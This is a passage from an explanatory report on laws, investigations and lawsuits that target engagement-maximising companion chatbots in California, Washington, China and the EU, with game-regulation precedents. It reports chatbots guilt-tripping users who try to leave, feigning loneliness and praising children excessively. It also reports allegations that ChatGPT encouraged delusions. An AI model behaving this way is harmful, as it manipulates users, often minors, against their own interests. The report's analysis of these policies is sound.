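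Legislators removed both requirements before the final votes. The Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) notes that the amendments significantly narrowed the bill. It also quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the rewards clause restricted speech. Under American constitutional law, the state would therefore need a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting how adults use them.

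The wording made that objection stronger than it had to be. A ban on unpredictable rewards addresses a specific technique that makes slot machines and loot boxes hard to stop using. But the phrase "encouraging increased engagement" could cover almost anything that makes a chatbot worth talking to, including a maths tutor's suggestion to try another problem, and the clause had no exception for engagement that benefits the user.

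California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Only one duty in the law directly concerns time. LegiScan's *Bill Text* requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break "at least every three hours." The earlier version required a notice every three hours for all users, but only to remind them that the chatbot was artificial.

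Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform by one estimate and about two hours by another, so a typical user would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. The game studies described earlier also suggest that reminders have little effect on people with an established habit.

California's governor, Newsom, signed further laws in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that they are meant to protect children and include limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit is a stronger restraint than a reminder, but it doesn't control what the chatbot does before time runs out.

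### Rules on manipulation elsewhere

Washington State's House Bill 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed in 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. The law's examples include prompting a child to come back for companionship, praising the child excessively to prolong use, feigning loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

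These examples match behaviour that researchers have documented, such as the needy replies in the farewell audit. The list is also narrower than California's dropped clause because it names specific techniques, and a helpful follow-up question isn't one of them.

An investigator could test compliance from outside by opening an account as a minor and saying goodbye. If a chatbot answers 1% of goodbyes with a guilt trip, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one:

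1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

One such reply wouldn't necessarily break the law, which requires only reasonable measures. A rate like PolyBuzz's 59% in the farewell audit would be much harder to defend, though the testers in that audit didn't pose as children.

China's rules on human-like AI services go further because they also protect adults. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 bars companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companion services must provide an easy way out, must not obstruct users who want to leave, and must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The ban on obstruction applies directly to chatbots that press users to stay when they say goodbye. The ban on certain design goals raises the same problem as OpenAI's promise, because inspectors would need to know why a company built its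 chatbot as it did.

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only if it distorts people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A guilt trip that keeps someone chatting for another minute would hardly cause that much harm. The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it could bind companies.

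| Measure | Duty most relevant to time spent | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Remind users to take a break every three hours | Users the company knows are minors | In force |
| Washington HB 2225 | Take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques | Minors | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours (draft wording) | All users | In force since July 2026 |
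| EU AI Act | Avoid manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Everyone | Ban in force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Expected to cover dark patterns and addictive design | Consumers | Not yet law |

The American laws leave most adults with little protection against replies meant to keep them chatting. They also depend on companies identifying minors. A rule that applies only to users a company knows are under 18 gives the company a reason not to find out. OpenAI already predicts which users are minors to avoid showing them ads, which suggests large companies could apply such rules more widely if they had to.

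Courts may also narrow these laws. When the California Senate considered the final version of SB 243, courts had already blocked two earlier state laws, one on addictive feeds and one on online services that children use. A company could argue that a ban on chatbot messages pleading with users to stay restricts speech. The state could reply that it is regulating a sales technique aimed at children.

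### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies make money from user engagement. The seven included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the federal investigations as part of the growing scrutiny that shaped the new state laws.

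That question could produce evidence that outsiders lack, such as records of how a company values an extra hour of chat or why it preferred one version of a model. But the FTC asked it under a power meant for studies, not penalties, and appears not to have published any findings yet. When the FTC used the same power on social media and video companies in December 2020, its report came out almost four years later. If this one takes as long, the chatbots it describes will no longer be in use.

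Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. No court has established that allegation. The company's bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, but it can prevent the state from collecting money outside the bankruptcy proceedings, so Kentucky could win its case and still have to wait with other creditors to be paid. A penalty also has less effect on a company that has already sold its product.

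OpenAI has far more to lose. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

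The states could win those cases without proving that OpenAI wanted more of users' time, since misleading people about safety can be illegal whatever the motive. So a verdict against the company wouldn't show that revenue caused ChatGPT's behaviour. The documents that the states obtain might be better evidence of motive, if they include the reasons for particular launches.

Legal pressure has already made one company give up chat time. In November 2025, after several families sued and regulators asked questions, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was losing money on its average user, so the change may have cost it less than it would have cost a profitable rival. The change did not restrict how the characters treated adults.

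### What regulators achieved with games

Regulators have more experience with games than with AI companions, and their clearest successes concern payment. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds to settle the FTC's charge that it had tricked players into buying things. The FTC said a confusing button layout let players buy an item by accident while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The order forbids Epic from charging people without their clear consent and from locking the accounts of those who dispute a charge. Epic paid another $275 million over children's privacy.

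In January 2025 the company behind Genshin Impact, a role-playing game with loot boxes, agreed to pay $20 million over charges that it had broken children's privacy rules and misled players about the odds and cost of rare prizes. The settlement requires a parent's consent before players under 16 can buy loot boxes. The company must also disclose loot box odds and the exchange rates of its in-game currencies, and let players buy the boxes directly with real money.

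These orders deal with the confusing currencies and hidden odds described earlier. A regulator can check compliance by looking at the screen or trying to buy something. Similar rules on prices would suit companion apps well. But neither order prevents a game from using daily rewards, streaks or appointments to bring players back, and neither would affect what a companion says when its user tries to leave.

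From November 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Heavy play on any given account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week after the rules began, an increase below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

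The data didn't identify players' ages and included adults, whom the rules didn't cover, so a real fall among minors could have gone undetected. Children could also have used their parents' accounts. The study covered one part of the games industry and predates the stricter limit of three hours a week that China introduced in 2021. It gives reason not to assume that setting a limit will reduce heavy use, but it doesn't prove that time limits fail.

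California's limits on chatbot sessions will face similar difficulties. A teenager who reaches the limit on one app can open another, use an adult's account, or run an open-weight model that no company supervises. Children have less reason to evade Washington's rule against guilt trips, because it changes how the chatbot treats them without cutting off a chat they want to continue.
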